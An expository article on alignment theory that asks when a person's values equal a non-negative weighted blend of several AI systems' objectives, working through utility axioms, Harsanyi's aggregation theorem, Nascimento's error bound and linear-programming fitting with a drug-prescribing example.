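# When a person's values can be written as a weighted blend of several AI systems' objectives

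## What it means to blend AI objectives into one person's values

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people want. Most alignment research tries to bring a single system's objectives closer to its user's. But a user can often consult several systems, from companies with different interests. Even if none of these systems pursues quite what the user wants, their objectives, added together in the right proportions, might still equal the user's values.

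Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) posed the question this way in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for a practical reason. A company that deploys an AI system may have its own motives for steering users, and better alignment techniques do not remove those motives. The researchers' follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), gives the example of a drug manufacturer that might choose not to align its medical assistant perfectly with doctors even if it knew how. But if a weighted sum of the systems' objectives matches the user's values, competition among misaligned systems might serve her about as well as one perfectly aligned system would. The first paper proves this under certain assumptions about how everyone behaves. We'll call the user Alice, as the papers do, and the systems AI 1, AI 2 and so on.

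### Preferences as numbers

Suppose Alice is a doctor who has to prescribe one of three drugs. The result depends on her action and on the state of the world, such as the patient's actual illness, which she may not know. An outcome is an action paired with a state, described in enough detail to settle everything that anyone involved cares about. A lottery is any choice or process that gives each outcome a stated probability. Prescribing a drug that cures seven patients in ten is a lottery, and so is a clinical trial that assigns treatments by coin toss.

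A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An agent maximises expected utility when it ranks lotteries by that average.

For simplicity, suppose all patients are alike, so that only the drug matters, and Alice scores the drugs by the good they do: 0.6 for drug 1, 0.5 for drug 2 and 0.3 for drug 3. These scores do more than rank the drugs. Drug 2's score is two-thirds of the way from drug 3's to drug 1's, so Alice is indifferent between drug 2 for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of drug 1 and a 1/3 chance of drug 3, because 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. Decision theorists use this kind of indifference to measure utility. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in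 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply Alice's scores by ten and subtract three, the drugs score 3, 2 and 0, but she ranks every lottery as before. Rescaling a utility function, which means multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, doesn't change the preferences it represents. Comparing one agent's raw numbers with another's is therefore meaningless without some further assumption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, two people may share every preference, while the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

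Why suppose that one list of numbers can capture anyone's preferences? Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that it can exactly when the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or judges them equally good.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over, so an agent that ranks x no lower than y, and y no lower than z, also ranks x no lower than z.
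- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that nothing can outweigh a small enough chance of it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use pieces of fruit to explain how the averaging follows from the axioms, and the same argument works for the drugs. Give drug 1, the best, a score of 1 and drug 3, the worst, a score of 0. By continuity, drug 2 is worth the same to Alice as a gamble with some chance of drug 1 and drug 3 otherwise. For her that chance is 2/3, so drug 2 scores 2/3. By independence, she can replace drug 2 with that gamble wherever it appears. A coin toss between drugs 1 and 2 is therefore worth the same to her as getting drug 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 and drug 3 otherwise,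 and 5/6 is the average of the two drugs' scores.

Philosophers dispute all four axioms. The disputes matter because a person who violates any axiom has no utility function of this kind, so there is no function for a weighted blend of the systems' objectives to match.

Treating each AI system as having a utility function is a modelling assumption. The function represents whatever the system's behaviour promotes, which might be its provider's commercial interest or a goal that training left slightly different from the intended one. The provider is the company, or the AI system acting for itself, that deploys a model to influence what users do.

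### Blends and the alignment error

Write U₁, U₂, …, Uₖ for the utility functions of the AI systems and u_A for Alice's. A blend is a sum of the systems' utility functions with non-negative weights, plus a constant:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

The weight w₁ sets how much AI 1's objective counts, and the constant adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change any preferences. Weights can be zero but not negative, because with negative weights a system with objectives exactly opposed to Alice's would count as a perfect match.

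When the weights add up to one, the blend is a convex combination, and the set of all convex combinations is the convex hull. If we ignore the constant, the hull of two systems is the line segment between their utility functions, and the hull of three is a triangle with a system at each corner. Adding a system can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so a match becomes easier to find as more systems, with more varied objectives, come on the market.

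An exact match is a lot to ask, and Collina and colleagues allow for a gap. A blend matches Alice to within ε if

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u_A(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state y. The alignment error is the smallest ε that any permitted weights and constant can achieve. Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.05 means that the best blend never misses Alice's score by more than a twentieth of the scale. This is a strict standard. A single badly scored outcome sets the error, however rare that outcome is and however good the fit elsewhere.

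Their definition also requires the weights to add up to one, mostly for convenience. It still covers weights that total less than one, because an imaginary system that scores every outcome zero can take the remaining weight. If the weights total more than one, most of their theorems still hold unchanged, but some error bounds loosen in proportion.

### Three drugs and three sponsors

Collina and colleagues illustrate a perfect match with medical assistants that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each assistant favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also its own company's product. Suppose there are three assistants, one for each of Alice's drugs, and each adds 0.3 to the score of its own company's drug.

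| | Alice | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average is Alice's utility plus 0.1 on every row. Each drug has one maker, so the 0.3 appears once per row and adds 0.1 to the average. Subtracting that 0.1 gives exactly Alice's utility, so the alignment error is zero.

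None of the three systems shares Alice's preferences. AI 2 ranks drug 2 highest, and AI 3 gives the worst drug the same score as the best. AI 1 ranks the three drugs in the same order as Alice and differs from her only on gambles. For example, the choice might be between giving everybody drug 2 and running a trial that gives each patient drug 1 or drug 3 on the toss of a coin. AI 1 scores the trial at 0.6 and drug 2 at 0.5. Alice scores the trial at 0.45 and prefers drug 2. The average of the three systems' scores also puts drug 2 higher, at 0.6 against 0.55 for the trial. An assistant can therefore agree with its user about every certain outcome and still give her bad advice when there is risk.

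An exact match is possible even if the sponsors' biases are unequal. If AI 3 added only 0.15 for its company's drug, weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would add the same 0.075 to every drug. Without AI 3, however, no convex combination matches exactly. The best one, half AI 1 and half AI 2, overrates drugs 1 and 2 by 0.15 and drug 3 not at all, which leaves an error of 0.075 after the best constant shift. If the weights need not add up to one, an exact match is possible again, since 0.375U₁ + 0.25U₂ + 0.1125 gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. But this works only because there are so few outcomes, so toy examples make a match look easier to get than it is. If a fourth drug had a benefit of 0.1 and no sponsor, no blend of AI 1 and AI 2 would fit exactly, whatever the weights.

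Advertisements can sway AI models in roughly the way the sponsor's bonus does in the example, by tipping a choice between drugs of similar merit. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 AI models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language account of the same experiment, the advertisements shifted choices among acceptable drugs and did not push the models towards unsuitable ones. The effect varied widely by provider, exceeding 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models, with no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. The experiment did not test whether the influences of rival sponsors would cancel out, because each question contained only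 one advertisement.

A match could also arise without sponsors. Collina and colleagues suppose that every developer aims at Alice's values and misses at random. Any one system may then be far off while the average of many comes close, as with repeated noisy measurements. This works only if the misses are independent, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the developers share.

### Merged models and collective choice

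Weighted sums of objectives are also common in AI engineering, where developers use them to train a single model. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual way to train a language model on several objectives. Developers combine reward models, which are programs that score the model's answers, and train the model to score well on the total. They choose weights that are non-negative and add up to one, so the total is a convex combination. Alice's three assistants, however, stay separate, each with its own bias, and no system runs on a weighted average of their objectives. Her weights describe how her values relate to the objectives on the market, and nobody has to know what those weights are.

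A blend combines the AI systems' objectives, not the models themselves. Engineers sometimes merge models by combining their internal parameters, but merging models that each specialise in one objective often produces sharp trade-offs between domains. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes these trade-offs to the specialists drifting apart during separate training. Even if a blend of objectives matched Alice's utility perfectly, a merged model might not behave as she wished.

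The other neighbouring problem is disagreement between people. When an AI system's actions affect many individuals, someone has to decide how to combine their conflicting preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as this problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the use of tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences turn into collective decisions. Alice's case involves no such compromise, because her values are given and the only issue is whether a blend of the systems' objectives can reproduce them. A second user with different values would need her own weights, and there might be none that work.

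### Harsanyi's problem with the roles changed

Even so, the most precise tool for Alice's question comes from the theory of collective choice. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi asked how the good of a society depends on the good of its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the problem for a fixed, finite population and a finite set of outcomes. Each individual has a ranking of all the lotteries over those outcomes, and a further ranking orders the lotteries by what is better overall. Harsanyi's theorem is that if all these rankings satisfy the four axioms, and the overall ranking respects whatever the individuals unanimously favour, then overall good is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

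Alignment researchers already use this result, usually treating the public as the individuals and an AI system as society. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the argument that if the AI system obeys the axioms, its utility function must be a weighted aggregate of human utility functions. Alice's question reverses the roles, with the AI systems as Harsanyi's individuals and Alice as his society.

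Replacing the people in Harsanyi's sum with AI systems leaves the mathematics the same but changes what the assumptions mean. Harsanyi's critics have long argued over whether the utilities in his sum measure well-being, a dispute that Greaves reconsiders. Nobody needs to settle that dispute for AI 1 and AI 2, because the blend only has to reproduce Alice's preferences. It doesn't have to be fair to the two systems, so giving one of them a weight of zero does it no wrong.

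The unanimity condition changes more. Harsanyi treated it as a moral principle that if every citizen finds one prospect at least as good as another, society should not rank it lower. Alice has no such obligation to follow the AI systems. Even if all of them rank x at least as high as y, she may prefer y and be right to. Whether the condition holds depends on Alice and the systems available, so it has to be checked case by case.

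## Harsanyi's theorem as a test for a blend

Alice can find out whether any blend matches her values without trying out weights. Harsanyi's theorem, which he proved for a society and its members, implies that some blend matches her values exactly if and only if she never prefers one lottery to another that every AI system ranks at least as high.

### The theorem and its versions

Suppose that every citizen ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that society has a ranking of its own which also follows expected utility. In 1955 Harsanyi added one more premise: whenever every citizen is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility function W is a weighted sum of the citizens' utility functions, plus a constant:

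W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The premise is stronger than it looks, because lotteries can have any combination of probabilities. Whole populations are seldom indifferent between two options, but adjusting the probabilities can often make everyone indifferent between two lotteries at once. Each of these ties restricts how society can rank the options.

The weights in this version can be negative, so a gain for some citizen might lower total welfare, an awkward result that d'Aspremont and Mongin point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. A stronger premise prevents this, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi suggested one in a footnote to his 1955 paper.

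Now put the AI systems in the place of the citizens and Alice in the place of society. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out three versions of the premise and the weights that follow from each:

| Version | Condition on Alice | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | If every AI system is indifferent between x and y, so is Alice. | Positive, negative or zero |
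| Semistrong | If every AI system ranks x at least as high as y, so does Alice. | Positive or zero |
| Strong | The semistrong condition holds and, if at least one of the agreeing systems strictly prefers x, so does Alice. | All positive |

De Meyer and Mongin (1995) proved in *A note on affine aggregation* that the condition in each row holds if and only if weights of the matching kind exist.

A blend needs weights that are positive or zero, so the version that matters for Alice is the semistrong one, which we have been calling the unanimity condition. The strong version is stricter than necessary. Suppose a new assistant, AI 4, scores treatments only by the colour of their packaging, which makes no difference to Alice or to the other systems. AI 4 ranks a blue box above a white one and the other systems are indifferent, so under the strong condition Alice would have to prefer blue too.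 She doesn't, but a blend can still match her values by giving AI 4 a weight of zero.

Economists also use a weaker condition, which constrains Alice only when every system strictly prefers x to y. Alone, it is a poor test, because the systems may never all strictly agree. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) discusses an example by John Weymark, restated here with three drugs. AI 1 scores them 1, 0 and 0, while AI 2 scores them 0, 1 and 1. Anything that raises one system's expected utility lowers the other's, so they never both strictly prefer the same lottery, and Alice satisfies the weak condition whatever her preferences are. Suppose she scores the drugs 0, 0 and 1. Every blend gives drugs 2 and 3 the same score, so none can match hers. She fails the semistrong condition, because both systems are indifferent between drugs 2 and 3 and she is not. De Meyer and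 Mongin repair the weak condition by assuming that all the systems strictly agree on at least one pair of lotteries.

### Why it works

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose Alice's utility function is a blend, and every AI system gives lottery p at least as high an expected utility as lottery q. The blend's expected utility is a weighted sum of the systems' expected utilities plus a constant, and no weight is negative. The blend therefore gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, so Alice ranks p at least as high as q.

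For the other direction, we have to show that if no blend matches Alice, there is a pair of lotteries on which she opposes all the systems. Suppose there are n possible outcomes. We can write each utility function as a vector, a list of n numbers that represents a point in n-dimensional space. A lottery is also a list of n numbers, the probabilities of the outcomes. If we multiply a utility vector u and a lottery p entry by entry and add up the results, we get the lottery's expected utility, written u·p.

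The blends form a convex cone in this space, because the sum of two blends is also a blend, and so is any positive multiple of a blend. If Alice's vector lies outside the cone, a hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates her vector from all the blends. This is the geometric form of Farkas' lemma, one of a family of results about systems of linear inequalities. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, brings 60 of these results under a single theorem.

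In algebra, the hyperplane gives us a vector d with three properties:

- Uᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every AI system i
- the entries of d add up to zero
- u_A·d < 0

The first and third properties put the systems on one side of the hyperplane and Alice on the other. The second comes from the constant in the blend. Adding a constant means adding a positive or negative multiple of the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so the cone contains both this vector and its negative. Both can be on the same side of the hyperplane only if they lie on it.

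The last step is to turn d into two lotteries. Since its entries add up to zero, its positive entries and its negative entries have the same total size, s. Dividing the positive entries by s and putting zeros elsewhere gives a list of probabilities, p. Doing the same with the negative entries, without their minus signs, gives another list, q. Then d = s(p − q), so every AI system ranks p at least as high as q, but Alice strictly prefers q, which violates the unanimity condition. If she never violates the condition, her vector must therefore lie inside the cone, and a blend matches her exactly.

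The indifference version has nearly the same proof. Nascimento observes that it is enough to add the negative of each system's utility function to the list before applying the argument, because a positive weight on the negative of AI 1's utility is the same as a negative weight on AI 1's utility.

Harsanyi's own proof was less general. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, he tacitly assumed that for every citizen there is some matter that affects only that citizen, and later authors showed that the theorem doesn't need this assumption. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, call it a mistake that prompted a series of new proofs. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) contains a proof that uses a separating hyperplane, which is the method used here.

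### A preference that no weights can reproduce

The drug example shows what a violation looks like. Suppose again that Alice can consult only AI 1 and AI 2, and that there is a fourth drug with a benefit of 0.1 and no sponsor. A trial gives each patient drug 1, drug 2 or drug 4, with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% respectively.

| | Alice | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
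| Drug 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Drug 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drug 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trial | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Both assistants rank the trial above drug 3, but Alice ranks drug 3 above the trial. This one disagreement rules out every blend, because a blend with weights w₁ and w₂ scores the trial higher than drug 3 by 0.04 × (w₁ + w₂), which cannot be negative.

The assistants agree because the trial includes both of their sponsors' drugs. Each sponsor's bonus raises its assistant's score for the trial by 0.06, which is more than the 0.02 by which Alice prefers drug 3 to the trial. Both assistants therefore prefer the trial, even though their biases favour different drugs.

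Both assistants rank drugs 1 and 2 above drug 3, and drug 3 above drug 4, and Alice agrees. The violation appears only when we also compare gambles. So a user may agree with the systems whenever they unanimously rank one guaranteed outcome above another, and still have values that no blend can match.

Allowing negative weights would not make a weighted sum match Alice's preferences. If the trial instead gives drugs 1 and 2 with a probability of one-sixth each and drug 4 with a probability of two-thirds, both assistants score it at 0.30, the same as drug 3. Any weighted sum of their utilities therefore also produces a tie, whatever the signs of the weights. Alice scores the trial at 0.25 and still prefers drug 3. Peitler and Schlag build their proof of the theorem around cases like this, where a weighted sum's scores for drugs 1, 2 and 4 determine its score for drug 3.

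Now bring back AI 3, whose sponsor makes drug 3. It scores drug 3 at 0.6 and the original trial at 0.28, so the assistants no longer agree against Alice. In fact a perfect match now exists:

(5/14)U₁ + (4/14)U₂ + (2/14)U₃ + 3/140

For drug 1, this comes to (4.5 + 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.3)/14 = 0.6, which is Alice's score, and the results for the other three drugs also match hers. Drug 4 still has no sponsor, but a match doesn't require an assistant for every drug, as long as in every comparison at least one assistant's bias doesn't outweigh Alice's preference.

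### When there is only one set of weights

With four drugs and three assistants, only the weights 5/14, 4/14 and 2/14 give an exact match. With the original three drugs, equal weights give an exact match, but so do weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0, and any weighted average of the two sets.

The weights are sure to be unique if the systems' utility functions and the constant are linearly independent, meaning that we cannot write any of them as a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Suppose two different sets of weights both gave Alice's utility function. Subtracting one blend from the other would leave a weighted sum of the systems' utilities and the constant that equals zero for every outcome. Because the two sets differ, at least one weight in this sum would not be zero, so we could write the function it multiplies as a weighted sum of the others, which contradicts independence.

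With three drugs, each utility function is a list of three numbers. Three assistants and the constant make four lists, which can't all be linearly independent. In general, with n outcomes, at most n − 1 systems can be independent of one another and of the constant. Realistic problems have far more outcomes than there are AI systems to consult, so a shortage of outcomes will rarely cause dependence. Similarity between systems is a more likely cause. For example, if two assistants have identical preferences, a blend can split weight between them in any proportion.

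When the functions are not independent, there are usually many solutions, but there can be just one. Suppose AI 3's utility function is the sum of AI 1's and AI 2's, those two are independent of each other and of the constant, and Alice has the same utility function as AI 1. Any weight on AI 3 would bring in some of AI 2's objective, and only a negative weight on AI 2 could remove it. Blends don't allow negative weights, so the only solution is to give AI 1 all the weight.

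Economists usually state the independence requirement in terms of preferences. Under their condition of independent prospects, each individual has some pair of lotteries on which that individual alone is not indifferent. For AI 1 in the four-drug example, we can use these two lotteries:

| | Alice | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% drug 1, 10% drug 4 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50% drug 2, 50% drug 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

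AI 2 and AI 3 are indifferent between the two lotteries, so any difference in a blend's scores must come from AI 1. The lotteries' scores differ by 0.42 for AI 1 and by 0.15 for Alice, so the weight on AI 1 must be 0.15/0.42, or 5/14. A weight found this way measures how strongly Alice responds to differences that only one system registers.

If some systems have no such pair of lotteries, a match can still exist. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) makes this point about a more general version of the theorem, in which the weights still exist but are no longer unique if the independent prospects condition partly fails. Even unique weights depend on the scales we choose. If we multiply all of AI 1's scores by ten, its weight drops to a tenth and the blend stays the same.

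### From a moral demand to a factual test

Harsanyi wanted to support utilitarianism, the view that we should judge social arrangements by the total or average well-being of the people in them. His argument is appealing because it seems to assume so little. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes him describing its philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial". The unanimity premise reflects the idea that a society has no interests apart from those of its members. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this ethical individualism and quote Harsanyi on what it excludes, namely "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

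Amartya Sen denied that the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem should be called utilitarian, and Peter Diamond objected that the theorem leaves no room for giving people fair chances. But its requirement that society respect unanimous preferences has wide support. Mongin and Pivato (2016) call this requirement the Pareto principle in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, and Zuber describes it as the most widely accepted principle for combining individual preferences into social ones.

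None of that support applies to Alice. She has interests of her own, since her concern for her patients is not made up of the interests of AI 1 and AI 2. When she prefers drug 3 to the trial and both assistants disagree, she wrongs nobody by keeping her preference. Her disagreement shows only that no blend of these two systems matches her values.

She might still learn something from the systems' agreement. If both assistants know more about pharmacology than she does and both report that a drug is safe, she has reason to believe it. But the unanimity condition applies to lotteries with fully described outcomes and given probabilities. The descriptions already include everything relevant about how the drugs work, so any remaining disagreement is about what is worth wanting.

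The change of roles does not affect the mathematics. De Meyer and Mongin state their result for any list of functions that meets a geometric condition, which expected utilities always meet, and they apply it to a case in which the "individuals" are not people. Consider a bet whose prize depends on which horse wins a race. For each horse, score the bet by the utility of the prize it pays if that horse wins. Suppose a gambler ranks one bet at least as high as another whenever its prize is at least as good no matter which horse wins. Under some standard assumptions, her utility for a bet is then a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights are her probabilities for the horses. The horses' possible victories take the place of Harsanyi's citizens. The condition on her ranking is a plausible description of how she ranks bets, and it does not depend on her owing anyone respect.

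Harsanyi needed only one direction of the theorem, that anyone who accepts his premises must accept that social welfare is a weighted sum. Alice can use both. A single pair of lotteries can prove that no blend exists, and a single set of weights can prove that one does. By Farkas' lemma, one of these proofs always exists, and either is easy to check once someone has found it.

In their results on competition, Collina and colleagues assume that the market contains AI systems whose objectives can be blended to match Alice's, either exactly or approximately. By Harsanyi's theorem, the exact version of this assumption is equivalent to Alice never opposing a unanimous ranking by the systems. A sceptic can therefore refute the exact version without searching through all possible weights, by finding one comparison in which every provider's system ranks the same option higher and Alice prefers the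 other. Even a very small disagreement of this kind rules out an exact match, though a close approximation might still be possible.

### An AI that serves everyone

People used Harsanyi's theorem in debates about AI long before anyone applied it to competing assistants. More than a decade ago, Alex Mennen used it in a LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. Such an AI would have to combine everybody's preferences. The obvious method is to put their utility functions on comparable scales and add them up, but many people dislike this. They worry, for example, that a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, would end up with everything.

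Mennen argued that they should accept it anyway, on three assumptions: every person and the AI rank lotteries by expected utility; the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does; and there is at least one pair of options on which every person has the same strict preference. It follows that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. With any other utility function, it might make a choice that is worse for every person.

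The third assumption is the minimum agreement that De Meyer and Mongin needed, and Mennen's argument shows how it works. Suppose everyone else is indifferent between A and B, but the AI strictly prefers B. Suppose also that everyone prefers some option C to another option D. Mix a small chance of C into A, and the same small chance of D into B. Everyone else prefers the first mixture, because it contains C where the second contains D. But if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the second, because its preference for B over A outweighs any preference for C over D. The AI then goes against a strict preference that everyone else shares. To avoid this, it has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, which is Harsanyi's original premise.

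One commenter objected that people don't have to like a theorem's conclusion, and that the proper response to someone who dislikes it is to ask which premise they reject. The same commenter noticed an unstated premise, that the people and their preferences stay fixed. If they can change, someone might create, destroy or alter people to shift the total, and Mennen edited the post to acknowledge this. Another commenter objected that the possibility of a bad choice doesn't settle the matter, and asked how likely it was and how bad the result would be. Mennen replied that nobody could rely on the AI never facing such a choice. If the only change were a special rule making the AI follow the unanimous choice whenever there is one, the AI would no longer rank lotteries by expected utility.

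This argument is strong for an AI that serves everyone. If the AI overrides a unanimous preference, it fails all the people it exists to serve, and its designers can prevent this by giving it a different utility function. The argument doesn't apply to Alice in the same way. The AI systems exist to serve her, so she fails in no duty by overriding them, and she can't redesign her values to make Harsanyi's theorem apply.

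Changes in the population also cause no problem here, though they do for Mennen. When a provider launches or withdraws a system, Alice's values don't change, and she can run the test again. A launch can create a match, as AI 3's did, but only a withdrawal can remove one.

If Alice followed Mennen's reasoning when only AI 1 and AI 2 were available, she would have to give up her preference for drug 3, because both systems rank the trial higher. The average benefit to her patients would fall from 0.30 to 0.28, and the companies that make drugs 1 and 2 would gain.

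## How far a person's values lie from the nearest blend

Alice can use Harsanyi's theorem to determine only whether her values are exactly a weighted blend of the AI systems' objectives. In practice they usually won't be, because even a slight violation of the unanimity condition rules out an exact blend. She then needs to know how far her values are from the nearest blend. Nascimento proved that this distance depends only on the size of her largest disagreement with a ranking all the systems share.

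### Half the largest violation

Suppose every AI system ranks lottery x at least as high as lottery y, but Alice prefers y. The size of this unanimity violation is the difference between her expected utilities, u_A(y) − u_A(x). Let v be the largest violation over all pairs of lotteries:

v = max { u_A(y) − u_A(x) : Uᵢ(x) ≥ Uᵢ(y) for every AI system i }

Let ε be the alignment error, as before, but allow the weights to have any total. Then

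ε = v/2

The formula holds whenever there are finitely many outcomes and x and y can be any lotteries over them. If v is zero, so is ε, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem again. For infinitely many outcomes, Nascimento proves that if no violation is larger than v, some blend comes within v/2 of Alice's utility everywhere. He writes ε for the limit we call v, so the bound appears in his paper as ε/2.

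We can check the formula on the four-drug example, in which Alice can consult only AI 1 and AI 2. Both assistants are indifferent between drug 3 and a trial that gives drugs 1 and 2 with a probability of one-sixth each and drug 4 otherwise. Alice scores drug 3 at 0.30 and the trial at 0.25, a violation of 0.05. If this is the largest violation, the nearest blend should miss her scores by 0.025. The blend (5/12)U₁ + (4/12)U₂ + 0.05 does exactly that:

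| | Alice | Nearest blend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.6 | 0.625 | +0.025 |
| Drug 2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | +0.025 |
| Drug 3 | 0.3 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Drug 4 | 0.1 | 0.125 | +0.025 |

An error of 0.025 is small compared with the error of a blend that ignores the AI systems. A blend that gives every system a weight of zero and scores every drug at 0.35 has an error of 0.25, which is half the range of Alice's scores and ten times as large. Because this error can be achieved without consulting any AI system, an alignment error is informative only if it is well below half the range.

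We can also express the violation in terms of choices. If we give the trial a one-in-eleven chance of being replaced by drug 1, the best drug, and drug 3 the same chance of being replaced by drug 4, the worst, Alice becomes indifferent between the two, since both score 3.1/11. Nascimento uses mixtures of this kind to define a small violation because philosophers and economists dispute whether differences in utility measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another.

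Both v and ε depend on the scale of Alice's utility function. If she scored the drugs from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, both numbers would be a hundred times larger, so readers need to know her scale to interpret an error. Rescaling the AI systems' utility functions changes neither number, because the weights adjust to compensate.

### Why the distance is half

The error is at least half the violation. Suppose a blend is within ε of Alice's utility everywhere, and every system ranks x at least as high as y. Then the blend does too. If Alice prefers y, the blend must underrate y, overrate x, or both. It can do each by at most ε, so her utility for y exceeds her utility for x by at most 2ε.

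The harder part is to show that some blend does this well. Choose any weights and let e be what is left of Alice's utility after we subtract the weighted sum:

e = u_A − (w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ)

The best constant lies midway between the highest and lowest values of e, and it leaves an error of half the difference between them. We therefore want weights that make this difference, the spread of e, as small as possible.

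Nascimento's proof treats the problem much like a game. One player, the fitter, chooses the weights. The other, the critic, chooses two lotteries x and y. The fitter wants to make the following quantity small, and the critic wants to make it large:

e(y) − e(x) = u_A(y) − u_A(x) + w₁[U₁(x) − U₁(y)] + … + wₖ[Uₖ(x) − Uₖ(y)]

If the fitter goes first, the critic responds with the lotteries at which e is highest and lowest, so the result is the spread. The smallest spread the fitter can achieve is 2ε.

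If the critic goes first, the fitter sees the lotteries before choosing weights. If some AI system strictly prefers y, its bracket is negative, and the fitter can make the total as low as he likes by giving that system an enormous weight. The critic can prevent this only by choosing lotteries for which every system ranks x at least as high as y. Then no bracket is negative, so setting all the weights to zero makes the total as low as possible, which is u_A(y) − u_A(x). This is the size of the unanimity violation, and the largest the critic can find is v.

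Going second helps in many games, but a minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. John von Neumann proved the first such theorem in 1928. The conditions hold here because the total is linear in the weights and in the lotteries' probabilities, and because any mixture of two lotteries is also a lottery. The two results are therefore equal, so 2ε = v.

Nascimento shows that with finitely many systems, a nearest blend always exists. This needs proof because the weights have no upper limit, so the fitter might otherwise do better and better with larger and larger weights and never reach a best choice.

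### Two systems with opposite aims

Nascimento uses a variation on Weymark's example to test whether competition between opposed systems helps Alice most. AI 1 scores three drugs 1, 0 and 0, and AI 2 scores them 0, 1 and 1. Alice scores them 0, α and 1, where α is at least 0 and less than 1.

The systems disagree completely about drug 1, but both are indifferent between drugs 2 and 3. Alice prefers drug 3 by 1 − α. This is her largest violation, so the nearest blend has an error of (1 − α)/2.

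If α is 0, the error is 0.5, which Alice could match without any AI systems by scoring every drug at 0.5. If α is 0.9, the blend 0.9U₂ + 0.05 scores the drugs 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, and no score is off by more than 0.05. This approximation is useful, but it gives drugs 2 and 3 the same score even though drug 3 is better.

The systems are equally opposed in both cases. The cases differ in how much Alice cares about the distinction that neither system's objective includes. Adding more systems whose objectives concern only drug 1 would not reduce the error.

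### Calculating the nearest blend

For a finite table of outcomes, a computer can find the nearest blend by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The programme is:

minimise t

subject to

−t ≤ w₁U₁(o) + … + wₖUₖ(o) + c − u_A(o) ≤ t for every outcome o

w₁, …, wₖ ≥ 0

The unknowns are the weights, the constant c and the error t, and the smallest possible t is ε. Boyd and Vandenberghe call this kind of fit a Chebyshev or minimax approximation in *Convex Optimization*. Their version doesn't restrict the signs of the weights, so we add the last line.

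The programme can leave out lotteries because the error on a lottery is the average of the errors on its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With n outcomes and k systems, the programme has k + 2 unknowns and 2n + k inequalities, which is a small problem for modern software even with thousands of outcomes.

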